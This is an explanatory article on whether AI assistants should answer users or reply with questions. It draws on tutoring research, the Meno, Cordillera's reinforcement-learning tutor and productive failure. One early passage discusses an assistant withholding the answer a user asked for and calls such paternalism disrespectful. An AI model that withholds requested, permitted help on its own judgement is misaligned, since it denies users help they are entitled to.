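# Assistants that ask questions instead of giving answers to preserve user autonomy

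## What it means to ask instead of tell

When someone asks an AI assistant for an answer, it can give one, or it can reply with a question, a hint or a prompt to reflect and leave the person to work it out. Tutors and counsellors have long faced the same choice, and some counsellors practise non-directive counselling, in which the client directs the conversation. One reason to ask is that people may learn more when they do the thinking. Another is that people should run their own lives. Although these reasons sound alike, acting on one sometimes leads to the opposite reply from acting on the other.

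Suppose a user types "solve 3x + 5 = 20". One assistant replies that x is 5, and perhaps shows how to get there by subtracting 5 from both sides and then dividing by 3. Another asks what the user could do to both sides to leave 3x by itself. Suppose another user describes an offer of better pay in a city far from their friends and types "should I take the job?" The first assistant recommends taking it, saying the higher pay outweighs the move. The second asks what the user would miss most after a year away.

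An assistant tells when it states a step, reason or conclusion, and elicits when it gets the user to produce one, usually by asking a question. Many replies do some of each. For example, the hint "start with the 5" gives the user the first step but leaves the arithmetic to them.

### Four kinds of question

Assistants ask at least four kinds of question, and only some of them leave the thinking to the user.

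| Kind | Purpose | About the equation | About the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Find out what the user wants | "Do you need the answer or the method?" | "Do you want a recommendation or a list of risks?" |
| Testing | Find out what the user knows | "What does 3x mean?" | "Do you know how much of the pay is bonus?" |
| Leading | Bring the user to an answer the asker already has | "What if you take 5 from both sides?" | "Won't you be lonely there?" |
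| Exploring values | Help the user find out what they care about | None: the equation has one answer | "What matters most to you here?" |

These kinds of questions differ in who has the answer. The user has the answer to a clarifying question, and the assistant may then tell them everything they asked for, so clarifying doesn't mean withholding help. When the assistant asks a testing or leading question, it already has an answer in mind. Only the user can settle a question about their values, and they may not have done so yet.

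The last example in the table comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people hand over judgement to language models. Its coding scheme classes such questions as "values redirect" and has a separate category for replies that leave the decision with the user, such as "This is ultimately your decision to make". An assistant can easily do one without the other. It can firmly recommend the job and add that the choice is the user's, or it can ask about values for ten turns and steer the user throughout. Even an open question may favour one side. "What feels right to you about this?", another of the study's examples, invites reasons in favour before any doubts.

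### Three senses of autonomy

People who defend asking often say that it preserves the user's autonomy. Autonomy here can mean reaching conclusions by one's own reasoning, being able to act without the assistant, or having one's choices respected, including the choice of what help to get.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Being able to act alone resembles the capacity, and respect for choices resembles the rights. The match is loose because Feinberg was thinking of how people govern their whole lives, and an equation is a small part of a life.

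A person can have some of the three without the others. A pupil who has memorised the steps can solve equations alone without reasoning about why the steps work. Someone who thinks carefully about decisions only when a chatbot supplies the questions is reasoning for themselves but still depends on the chatbot.

The most important conflict for assistants arises when a user asks for an answer and gets a question. The question may build the user's skill, but the user did not ask to be taught. Part of the right to autonomy is protection from paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models from a written specification of how they should behave, includes a similar principle that the model should treat users as intelligent adults. It calls withholding help on the assumption that a person cannot handle it "both disrespectful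 and usually mistaken". A tutor who withholds an answer usually assumes that the pupil can handle the problem. This assumption is kinder, but the person still doesn't get the answer they wanted.

A defender of asking might reply that a person who always takes the answer ends up dependent, and that dependence is itself a loss of autonomy. Philosophers disagree about whether it is. Some hold that people who form their desires and plans under someone else's control are not autonomous, even if they willingly accepted that control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that, on this view, the word "autonomous" applies only to ways of living that a particular theory approves of. The same dispute arises in a milder form over someone who freely decides never to learn algebra and to let a machine do it.

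*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support human agency, scores support for learning and respect for decisions separately. Under "Encourage Learning", a reply loses seven points for giving a final answer or complete solution and four for failing to ask guiding questions. Under "Defer Important Decisions", a reply loses eight points for making the decision or pushing hard for one option, and four for subtler steering such as biased framing. The decision rubric has no deduction for failing to ask a question, so respecting a decision, as this benchmark defines it, does not require asking one. An assistant can give advice about the job without losing points if it sticks to what it can know, admits the limits of its advice, and says that the decision is important and belongs to the user.

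An assistant can easily settle some of these conflicts by asking, "Do you want the answer, or do you want to practise?" Other conflicts remain, because a student who enrols in a course on Monday may ask the tutor never to give answers, then beg for one on Thursday night. Both are the student's choices, though in a school the teacher may have made the first one.

### The doubled square

A much older example shows how much a question can contain. In *Extract from Meno Dialogue*, a scene Plato wrote around 385 BC (translated by Benjamin Jowett), Socrates questions a slave boy about geometry while the boy's master, Meno, looks on. Socrates wants to show that learning is recollection, so he insists that he is only asking, not teaching.

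Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet. The boy works out that its area is 4 square feet and agrees that a square twice as large would have an area of 8. Socrates asks how long the sides of the larger square would be, and the boy says they would be double, or 4 feet. Socrates then draws a square with 4-foot sides, and the boy sees that it holds four copies of the original, so its area is 16 square feet instead of 8.

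The side must therefore be longer than 2 feet and shorter than 4. The boy tries 3, but that gives an area of 9 square feet, and he needs 8. When Socrates asks again, the boy says he does not know. Socrates tells Meno that the boy is better off, since he was confidently wrong before and now wants to find out.

Socrates then starts a new drawing. He puts four of the original squares together, making the large square of area 16 again, and asks: "does not this line, reaching from corner to corner, bisect each of these spaces?" It does. Four such lines, one across each small square, enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each line cuts a small square of area 4 into two halves of area 2, and the tilted square contains four of those halves:

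4 × 2 = 8.

The side of the doubled square is therefore the diagonal of the original one. *Plato's Meno*, a set of McGill University mathematics notes, gives the diagonal's length in modern notation as √8 = 2√2 feet, or about 2.83. No fraction equals that number exactly, so the boy could never have found it by guessing fractions of a foot. He needed a different idea, and Socrates provided it by drawing the diagonal and supplying the word "diagonal".

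Meno agrees afterwards that the answers were all the boy's own. That is fair for the first half of the lesson, where the boy proposed 4 and 3 himself and found by his own multiplication that both were wrong. In the second half he mostly agrees and counts, while Socrates makes statements in the form of questions, such as "Does not this line bisect each of these spaces?" The boy checks the solution, which has some value, but he does not find it himself.

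The boy could at least check his answer by counting the triangles. Someone who hears "won't you be lonely there?" has no similar check and may mistake the asker's opinion for their own, so leading questions seem to deserve more suspicion in personal decisions than in geometry.

Socrates claims only that the boy's new notions have been "stirred up in him, as in a dream", and that he would need to be asked the same questions many times, in different forms, to know the matter as well as anyone. Plato never shows the boy working alone. Asking him a week later to double a square of side 3 would be a simple way to test whether he could.

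### Temporary help, and how much of it

Educational researchers use the term "scaffolding" for help that is fitted to what a learner can already do. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) traces the term to a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross about adults helping children build a wooden pyramid. The article describes scaffolding as help that lets a child or novice do something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". The adult judges what the child can do, adjusts the support to match, watches the result and judges again. The support may narrow the task or draw attention to the part that matters, but it can also include telling, as when the adult shows a more advanced solution.

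Scaffolding must also be temporary. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of later research, lists three marks of scaffolding: the help responds to the learner's current level, it fades, and responsibility passes to the learner. Pea argues that support which never fades should be called "distributed intelligence", meaning that the person and the tool accomplish the task together. Such support isn't wrong in itself, since many activities are impossible without computers and nobody expects people to learn to do them without one. But an assistant that asks the same helpful questions forever does not fulfill a developer's promise that users will manage alone later, because that promise requires the help to fade.

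Pea also worries about learners who produce the right forms without understanding them. He compares them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. A pupil who has learned to say yes to leading questions is in a similar position.

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem of how much help to give students, and when, the "assistance dilemma". Their article was about experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that coach students through problems. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which takes the problem as a training goal for a language model, says that giving information makes the student's work accurate and efficient, while withholding it forces the student to generate solutions and draw on what they already know. Help given too early can cut off productive struggle, the effort on a problem the student can't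 yet solve that improves later learning. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) says that help given too late leaves the student "wheel spinning", stuck and frustrated.

According to *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), students overuse answers that are too easy to get, and they give up on repairing a mistake when getting help takes too much work. A tutor that answers every request for help with another question makes students put in more effort, so some will think harder and others will stop using it.

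LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, says on its page *Assistance dilemma* that neither side will win the long debate between direct instruction and discovery. It proposes to work out the best level of help from the instructional goal and what the student already knows. This is sensible but hard to do, because a tutor cannot see what the student knows. In the training set-up of *The Assistance Dilemma*, the tutor has only the problem and the dialogue so far to go on. The proposal also assumes an instructional goal, which a question like "Should I take the job?" may not have.

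### Reading the tests

To find out whether asking made people more capable, a researcher has to test them without the assistant. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, distinguish learning, a relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations, from performance, which is what can be measured during practice or straight after it. They warn that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. In their example, a newcomer to a city who rides the bus to work every day gradually learns the route, but nobody can tell until they have to drive.

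An assistant can produce the reverse case, good performance without learning. Two students might each score 9 out of 10 with a chatbot open, but without it one scores 8 and the other 3. The first test can't distinguish them because it measures each student together with the chatbot. Asking the students how much they learned doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to mistake smooth practice for learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork also report. Better evidence is independent performance, meaning the score on a task once the assistance is removed, preferably after a delay and on problems the person has not seen. Even that captures only one sense of autonomy, because it shows whether people can act without the assistant but not whether they wanted the lesson.

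Researchers usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), a standard deviation being a measure of the usual spread of scores. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, gives the formula:

effect size = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation.

If one group averages 74 on a test, the other averages 71, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. An effect of 0.23 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th.

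Whether 0.2 is a large effect depends on the benchmark. In the 1960s, the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, based on a few tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials in education and found a median of 0.10. He therefore proposes calling effects below 0.05 SD small, 0.05 to just under 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large. His later article, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), reports that 36% of effects in such trials fall below 0.05. These benchmarks apply to schoolchildren's scores on standardised tests, so they don't help in judging a chatbot for career decisions.

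The measured effect of a programme can also vary widely depending on how researchers study it. Researchers' own tests, closely matched to what they taught, often show effects two to four times as large as broad state tests do. Effects also tend to be larger right after the teaching ends than months later, and larger among students who used the programme than among all those who were offered it.

The comparison group matters most when evaluating asking against telling. Students whose tutor asks questions might outperform students with no tutor by 0.3 standard deviations but do no better than students whose tutor explains. The first result would be a good reason to provide tutoring, but only the second comparison would test whether asking works better than explaining.

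## Human tutors and early tutoring programs that asked rather than explained

Much of the early research comparing tutors who ask with tutors who explain came from the Learning Research and Development Center at the University of Pittsburgh. Researchers there first studied human tutors. Later they built programs that could either ask or explain, so that two groups of students could work through the same problems in the same order and differ only in what the program asked them and what it explained.

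### One tutor, two styles

Rosé, Moore and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring*, had one tutor teach basic electricity in two styles. Twenty undergraduates with little or no background in the subject took web lessons and used a simulated electronics workbench. The tutor watched a copy of each student's screen and sent typed messages, mostly when the student got something wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one style. In the Socratic style, the tutor asked questions from the start and gave away as little as possible. In the didactic style, she explained first and then asked questions about the explanation.

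Students often tried to measure a voltage across a closed switch, which has none because the charge is the same at both ends. In one Socratic dialogue about this mistake, the tutor asked whether the switch was a source, like a battery, or a load, like a light bulb. The student said it was a source, and the tutor asked why. After a few more questions, the student had worked out that it was neither, that it had no voltage across it, and where the leads should go instead. In a didactic dialogue about the same mistake, the tutor explained the principle in one long message and asked only where the leads could go. The student suggested the light bulb, because "it seems to be my only source". The tutor replied "Right", although only the location was correct, since a bulb is a load.

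On a 40-question test, the Socratic group's average score rose from 10.4 to 27.5 and the didactic group's from 14.3 to 25.5. The difference in gains was large, about 1 SD, but with only 20 students it didn't meet the usual standard for ruling out chance (p < 0.1, rather than p < 0.05). The Socratic group also happened to have higher average scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test (1161 against 961). When Rosé and colleagues adjusted for SAT scores, which they had for 17 students, the evidence for a Socratic advantage became weaker still (p > 0.2). They also note that, on each of the 47 rules in the course, more Socratic than didactic students improved. This is weaker evidence than 47 independent results would be, because the same 20 students produced all of them and an abler group would have led on most of the rules.

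Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, went further and stopped tutors from giving explanations or feedback. The tutors were helping students study a text about the heart and circulation. At first they taught however they liked, and did most of the talking. Then the researchers told them to only prompt the students. LearnLab's *Prompting* gives an example of such a prompt from a later experiment. A student reads about the blood supply to the kidneys and asks, "why to the kidneys?" The tutor says only, "Could you elaborate on what you just said?" The student explains that she doesn't see why the kidneys have a system of their own, and the tutor asks her to click "Next" without answering her question.

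Students with these tutors learned just as much as students whose tutors had taught naturally. This is evidence against both the idea that tutoring works because tutors explain things well and the idea that replacing explanations with questions improves it. Michelene Chi and colleagues credit the students' learning partly to longer and deeper exchanges with the tutor and partly to reading more of the text themselves. Better readers got more out of the text, so the lack of explanations might have hurt weak readers more.

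### When dialogue beats reading

Students who talk more to their tutors tend to learn more. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) point out in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* that motivated or articulate students might talk more and learn more whatever the tutor does. They ran seven experiments to test whether the dialogue itself improves learning. The subject was qualitative physics, in which students explain in words, without equations, why things move as they do. Some students talked or typed to a human tutor, some typed to one of two programs, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor, and the control groups studied texts. Everyone covered the same content, because extra material from a tutor could itself improve learning.

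Dialogue was clearly better than reading only when students who had never taken college physics studied material meant for students who had. The advantage was then large. When the material matched the students' level, whether they were beginners or more advanced, dialogue was not reliably better than reading.

An example from the same article suggests why. A student asks why the heart goes "lub, dub". A written explanation might start with the heart's four chambers, two powerful ventricles and two weaker atria. A tutor who wants to elicit the explanation asks how many chambers the heart has, and the student replies, "What's a chamber?" The tutor then says that it is a muscular bag that collects blood and squeezes it out. A reader who didn't know the word would be lost in the first sentence of the text, whereas the tutor's question exposes the gap, which the tutor then fills by telling. Eliciting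 helps here mainly by showing the tutor what to tell, and a reader who already knows what a chamber is would gain little from it.

Dialogue's advantage over reading also depends on what else the readers do. VanLehn and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that tutoring usually beat reading a text or watching a lecture, but usually did not beat reading combined with solving problems or answering questions. Two experiments by Martha Evens and Joel Michael, both on predicting how medical events affect the heart and circulation, show the contrast. In one, students with expert tutors did better than students who only read a text the tutors had written on the same material. In the other, all the students made predictions on a computer and got feedback. After a wrong prediction, one program printed an explanation and the other started a dialogue, and the two groups learned about equally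 well.

Much of the benefit of a questioning tutor may therefore come from making students attempt something, which a good worksheet can also do. Students may not have to answer aloud. In another experiment in the review, students who watched a lecture with deep questions inserted into it learned more than students who worked with a computer tutor, although the questions may also have added content.

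### How fine-grained the questions should be

In 2011 Kurt VanLehn published a review of experiments on human tutors, computer tutors and no tutoring. "No tutoring" meant teaching the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). He sorted the programs by how much work the student and the program discussed at a time. According to VanLehn's slides (2012), a student using an answer-based program solves the problem on paper and enters only the answer, while a student using a step-based program enters each step. A substep-based program also asks about the reasoning behind a step. The effect sizes below come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, and the equation from the previous section illustrates each type.

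| Tutor | What the student does with 3x + 5 = 20 | Effect compared with no tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | Enters x = 5 | 0.31 SD |
| Step-based program | Enters 3x = 15, then x = 5 | 0.76 SD |
| Substep-based program | Also says why subtracting 5 is allowed | About the same as step-based |
| Human | Talks it through | 0.79 SD |

Most researchers had expected each row to show more learning than the one above it. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, calls this the interaction granularity hypothesis and argues that the evidence favours an "interaction plateau", in which learning rises up to step-based tutoring and then levels off. Human tutors were also less effective than their reputation suggested. Earlier research had credited them with gains of up to 2.3 SD over ordinary classes, partly because some of those tutors kept students on a topic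 until they had mastered it.

A step-based program already requires the student to produce every line of the solution. The plateau therefore suggests that once students are producing the steps, questioning them about the reasoning in between adds little on average. It is not evidence for telling students the answers. The averages come from experiments with different subjects and tests, so small differences between them are not meaningful. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reports a median gain of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations, but warns that the results depended heavily on whether researchers used local or standardised tests.

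### Cordillera, a program that learned when to ask

Chi, Jordan and VanLehn point out that the plateau has at least two possible explanations. The small questions may be worthless, or tutors may be bad at choosing when to ask them. There is some evidence that human tutors choose badly. Michelene Chi and colleagues describe an analysis of two professional physics tutors who used up to eight tactics to teach a single rule, with no link between the tactic and whether the student learned. On one problem examined more closely, a student showed confusion six times and the tutor ignored it five times.

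Min Chi (a different researcher from Michelene Chi) tested the second explanation with Cordillera, a program that taught college students about work and energy through typed dialogue. At each small step, Cordillera could elicit the answer from the student or tell it to them. For example, if a student needed the speed of a rock, the program could ask which principle would help (the definition of kinetic energy) and then ask for the equation, or it could give both itself. It made about 260 such choices per student over seven problems, so the assistance dilemma came up roughly once a minute.

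A program that elicited answers could still give them eventually. *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (Chi, 2009) includes a sample script in which the program asks which objects the student would treat as the system. If the student answers wrongly, it asks a simpler question, about which objects are in the problem. If the student gets that wrong too, it states the answer. A student who wanted to be told the answer could therefore get it by being wrong twice. To keep errors in language understanding out of the experiment, a person matched each typed answer to a list of expected ones but made no teaching decisions.

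#### The model

Min Chi used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which choices lead to the highest reward. (Developers have since used it to train language-model tutors.) She modelled the tutoring as a Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices whose results partly depend on chance. It has four parts:

- The states describe the situation when the tutor has to choose. Each state combines a few features of the dialogue, such as how difficult the step is and how wordy the tutor has been.
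- The actions are elicit and tell.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after each action. Chi estimated them by counting: if the tutor had told 10 times in some state and the dialogue had moved to a particular next state 7 times, the probability was 0.7.
- The reward is the student's normalised learning gain multiplied by 100, and it arrives only at the end.

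The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

normalised gain = (post-test − pre-test) ÷ (1 − pre-test).

A student who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum score of 1 has gained 0.3 of a possible 0.6, which is 0.5, so the reward is 50. This measure lets the program compare students who started at different levels.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and the program finds it by giving every state s a value:

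V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)].

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ was 0.9, so each decision that comes before a reward reduces its value by 10%. Since the reward comes at the end, the program works backwards, updating the values repeatedly until they barely change. In each state it then picks the action that gives the maximum.

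An example with invented numbers shows how the tutor chooses between eliciting and telling. Suppose the tutor is in the middle of a dialogue, so the immediate reward is 0, and the next state is either a promising one with a value of 60 or a poor one with a value of 30. In the recorded dialogues, eliciting led to the promising state 5 times out of 10, and telling did so 7 times out of 10.

Elicit: 0.9 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30) = 40.5

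Tell: 0.9 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30) = 45.9

The policy is to tell. But if three of those seven students had gone the other way, telling would have scored 37.8 and the policy would have been to elicit. With so few students, a handful of dialogues can determine a rule, so Chi also calculated how much the expected reward would vary if the true probabilities differed somewhat from the counts.

She also assumed that different principles might need different teaching methods, so she learned a separate policy for each of eight principles, plus a general one for steps that involved none of them. Each policy used only a few of the 50 candidate features. *The More the Merrier?* (Chi, VanLehn and Litman, 2010) prints one policy for kinetic energy in full. It used three features with two levels each, which makes eight states. The policy elicited the step from the student in five states, told the student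 the step in one, and allowed either action in the other two. It told when the step was easy, the tutor's talk so far had been dense with physics concepts, and the tutor's turns had been short. A teacher would be unlikely to propose that rule, and nobody has explained why it should work.

#### The results

Chi needed data on what happened after each choice, so in 2007 she had 64 students use a version that chose at random. In 2008 she tested a first learned policy on 37 students, and it did no better than chance. For the main experiment in 2009, she changed several things at once, including the features and the reward. She trained one set of policies to maximise learning gains and another to minimise them, using a reversed reward of 100 × (1 − normalised gain). She assigned students to the two versions at random, and 57 finished.

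| Version of Cordillera | Students | Share of choices that were "elicit" | Average normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices (2007) | 64 | 50% | 0.28 |
| First learned policy (2008) | 37 | 44% | 0.30 |
| Trained to help least (2009) | 28 | 76% | 0.31 |
| Trained to help most (2009) | 29 | 76% | 0.49 |

In the 2009 experiment, the students whose tutor was trained to help most scored 0.86 SD higher on the post-test, after adjustment for their pre-test scores. They did better on seven of the eight principles, although both groups got the same share of questions. The more successful tutor asked more about work, kinetic energy and potential energy, and told more about weight and total energy, and its students learned more about both sets of topics. Chi and colleagues conclude that learning depends on how well a tutor asks, not how often. The version trained to help least asked far more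 than the random version, but its students learned only about as much, which supports this conclusion.

The comparison overstates the successful policy's advantage, because the other policy was designed to be unhelpful. The random version is a fairer comparison, and the successful policy clearly outperformed it too, but the students who used the random version took part two years earlier, and Chi did not assign students to the two versions at random. The policies also decided when to ask students to justify a step, and the successful one did this slightly more often (about 43 times per student against 40), so the gain may not be due only to the choice between eliciting and telling. All the students took the post-test without the tutor after finishing the problems, so it measured independent performance, but it was the same test they had taken at the start, and Chi did not test them again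 later.

Other attempts have been less successful. Chi had used expected reward to choose between policies, but found that it poorly predicted how they did with real students. Some policies with excellent expected rewards taught no better than random choices. A later dissertation from her group, Zhou's *Improving Student Learning Through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Induced Pedagogical Policies*, reports that learned policies for choosing between eliciting and telling did not beat random ones. Zhou then turned to policies that choose both whole problems and single steps. Cordillera shows that the timing of questions can matter a great deal, but nobody has turned its policies into advice that a tutor could follow.

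### Why having to answer might help

The usual explanation for the benefits of eliciting is that people learn more from material when they explain it to themselves, which is called the self-explanation effect. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a passage on the circulatory system after reading it, while 10 others read the passage twice. The students who explained improved more. Those who explained the most also understood the most, though this may partly be because more able students find more to explain.

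If this is the mechanism, a tutor's question helps by getting the student to explain, and it hardly matters how clever it is. That would account for the success of tutors who said little more than "could you elaborate?" It might also account for the plateau, since a student who has to enter every step may already be explaining the steps silently.

The main objection is that explaining every line can easily take longer than rereading it, so the extra time might be what helps. The same objection applies to the 2001 experiment, where the prompted students read more. Time cannot explain the result in Cordillera, where the two groups spent an average of 260 and 265 minutes on the problems, or the trend in the electricity lessons, where the Socratic students spent slightly less time than the didactic ones (193 minutes against 199). But Cordillera is not much evidence for self-explanation, because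 both groups answered about the same share of questions and only one did well.

Getting stuck may matter more for learning than talking does. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring by expert human tutors. Students rarely learned a principle unless they had reached an impasse, however the tutor explained it. Once they were stuck, explanations sometimes helped. The study was observational, but it suggests that questions can be useful even when the student can't find the answer. A question can make a student notice a difficulty that they would have missed if the tutor had simply explained, and the student then has a reason to listen to the explanation.

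## Letting students struggle before teaching them

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, deliberately lets students get stuck in a teaching method he calls productive failure. Students first try to solve a problem that requires a concept they haven't learned, and then a teacher explains the concept. In direct instruction, the teacher explains the concept before students solve problems.

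In the method described in *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023), the teacher first sets a problem that students can attack in several ways with what they already know and without much calculation. Alone or in small groups, the students produce as many solutions as they can. The teacher encourages them to keep going but gives no hints and doesn't say whether an idea is right, so they have to judge that from the results. They usually fail to find the standard solution. The teacher then compares their solutions with one another, works through the standard one, and shows what it does that theirs did not. Afterward, the students work on practice problems.

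### The most consistent striker

In Kapur's best-known problem, the managers of a football club want to hire the most consistent of three strikers. Students get a table of the goals each player scored in 20 seasons and have to invent a formula for consistency. The usual answer is the standard deviation, which nobody has taught them. Kapur chose the numbers so that the obvious methods fail. All three players average 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19.

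*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) reports that groups of three students came up with about seven solutions each, but no group found the standard deviation. Some drew graphs, some counted how often a player scored exactly the average, and some added up the changes from one year to the next. Several of these methods give the following results for the three strikers.

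| Measure | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Best season minus worst | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Seasons with exactly 14 goals | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum of yearly changes, keeping plus and minus signs | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Average size of yearly change, ignoring signs | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.63 | 2.39 | 3.45 |

If students keep the signs when they add up the year-to-year changes, rises cancel falls and the sum is the last season minus the first. Arwen began and ended on 14 goals, so his sum is 0 and he looks perfectly consistent, although his total went up or down by 4 or 5 every year. Ignoring the signs fixes this but makes the result depend on the order of the seasons. Arwen alternated between better and worse years, so he looks almost as erratic as Right. If he had scored the same 20 totals in ascending order, his average change would drop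 from 4.4 to about 0.5.

The standard deviation avoids both problems by measuring how far each season is from the average:

SD = √[sum of (goals − 14)² ÷ 20].

Squaring makes every difference positive, and the order of the seasons no longer matters. Backhand's squares add up to 114, so his result is √5.7, or about 2.39, which makes him the most consistent of the three. A student whose own method has just given Arwen a score of 0 knows what squaring is for, while a student who hears the formula first may see it as just one more step to remember.

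### Equal skill, better understanding

Kapur and Bielaczyc tested the method with 74 ninth-grade boys at a school in Singapore. One class of 39 spent two lessons on the striker problem and two being taught. The other class, of 35, had four lessons of direct instruction from the same teacher, with more practice problems. Only this second class got homework. Afterwards, everyone took a test with three kinds of question, each marked out of 10.

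| Kind of question | Problem first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: calculate a standard deviation | 8.70 | 8.69 |
| Data analysis: compare two sets of data | 7.39 | 5.97 |
| Conceptual insight: judge flawed measures | 6.12 | 3.01 |

The classes were equally good at the calculation. The first class scored about 1.4 SD higher on conceptual insight, a very large difference, but the questions favoured those students because they had practised judging flawed measures of consistency in their lessons. The data analysis result is harder to dismiss, because those questions closely resembled the practice problems, yet the class that had done more of these problems scored lower. Still, with only one class in each group, any other difference between the classes could have affected the results.

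Kapur's *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) reports two experiments in which students were randomly assigned to try a problem either before or after being taught. Again, both groups were good at the procedures, but the students who tried the problem first understood the concept better. They were also better at transfer, or applying what they had learned to a new kind of problem.

Students might benefit simply from seeing several wrong solutions, in which case a teacher could save time by handing them out. Kapur and Bielaczyc tested this with two more classes. One invented solutions as before. The other studied and ranked seven typical solutions from the earlier experiment, which were neatly written up, and got help whenever they didn't understand. The inventors scored higher on conceptual insight (4.77 against 3.44) and on a transfer question (7.50 against 5.08), while the two classes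 did about equally well on the rest. In a third comparison, the teacher of the explanation-first class spelled out ten key points about the concept, such as why the differences must be positive. The inventors still did better on conceptual insight, but not on the other measures.

These results favour eliciting over telling, but Kapur's way of eliciting differs greatly from Socratic tutoring. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes an experiment with 109 seventh-graders in which one class got hints, clarifications and question prompts while working on the problem. These students learned less than those who struggled without help, and not significantly more than those who had direct instruction. In a similar experiment by Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel, prompts led students to better solutions but not to better test scores. Kapur suggests that students may not be ready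 to use guidance so early. If so, a tutor who breaks the problem into small questions may help a student reach a better answer without helping them learn more.

### The average across studies

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons from 53 studies with more than 12,000 participants. On average, students who tried problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations (SD) higher on conceptual understanding and transfer than students who got the explanation first. For procedural skill, the difference was close to zero (−0.03 SD).

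Lessons that begin with a problem vary in how closely they follow Kapur's design, so Sinha and Kapur checked each study for seven features, including group work, several possible solutions, and teaching that builds on what the students came up with. The more of these features a study had, the larger the advantage tended to be, up to 0.58 SD. However, the studies that followed the design most closely were mostly the less controlled ones. Studies that compared whole classes had 77% of the features on average, whereas randomised experiments that changed only the order had 32%. Sinha and Kapur found no sign that the type of study explained the pattern, but study type and number of features overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

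They also estimate a true effect of 0.87 SD after allowing for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. That estimate uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is a safer figure for what a teacher can expect.

For children in second to fifth grade, explaining first worked slightly better on average (by 0.09 SD). Younger children may know too few strategies to produce useful attempts, or to see what is wrong with them, though the studies of this age group also followed the design less closely. Explaining first also worked slightly better for general skills, such as designing a fair scientific experiment. A student who changes two things at once still gets a result and may never notice the mistake, whereas students working on the striker problem can see that a formula gives a silly answer.

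### The case for explaining first

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) is the best-known argument against letting beginners work things out for themselves. It starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Working memory can store only about four to seven new items, and a person can perhaps work with only two or three of them at once. Almost all new items are lost within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. These limits don't apply to knowledge already in long-term memory, which is why a chess master can take in a position from a real game at a glance but is no better than a beginner at remembering pieces placed at random.

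A beginner who searches for a solution must keep track of the goal, the current state of the problem and the moves already tried. According to Kirschner and colleagues, this uses up the working memory that learning requires, so people can search for a long time, and even find the answer, while learning almost nothing. A worked example, which shows every step of a solution, removes the search and lets the student study why each step follows from the last. In experiments by John Sweller and Graham Cooper in the 1980s, algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the same equations themselves. Other researchers have replicated the result many times in other subjects.

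The advantage of worked examples shrinks as students learn more and eventually reverses, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Someone who can already solve 3x + 5 = 20 gains nothing from reading the steps and has to spend effort matching them to what they know, so solving a new equation is better practice. A tutor should therefore explain a lot to beginners and ask more questions as they improve, which is similar to scaffolding.

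Kirschner and colleagues also cite Richard Clark's finding that when students could choose between versions of a course, less able students who chose the less guided version tended to enjoy it but learned less from it. Respecting people's choice about how much help they get can therefore leave them less capable, even when they choose less help.

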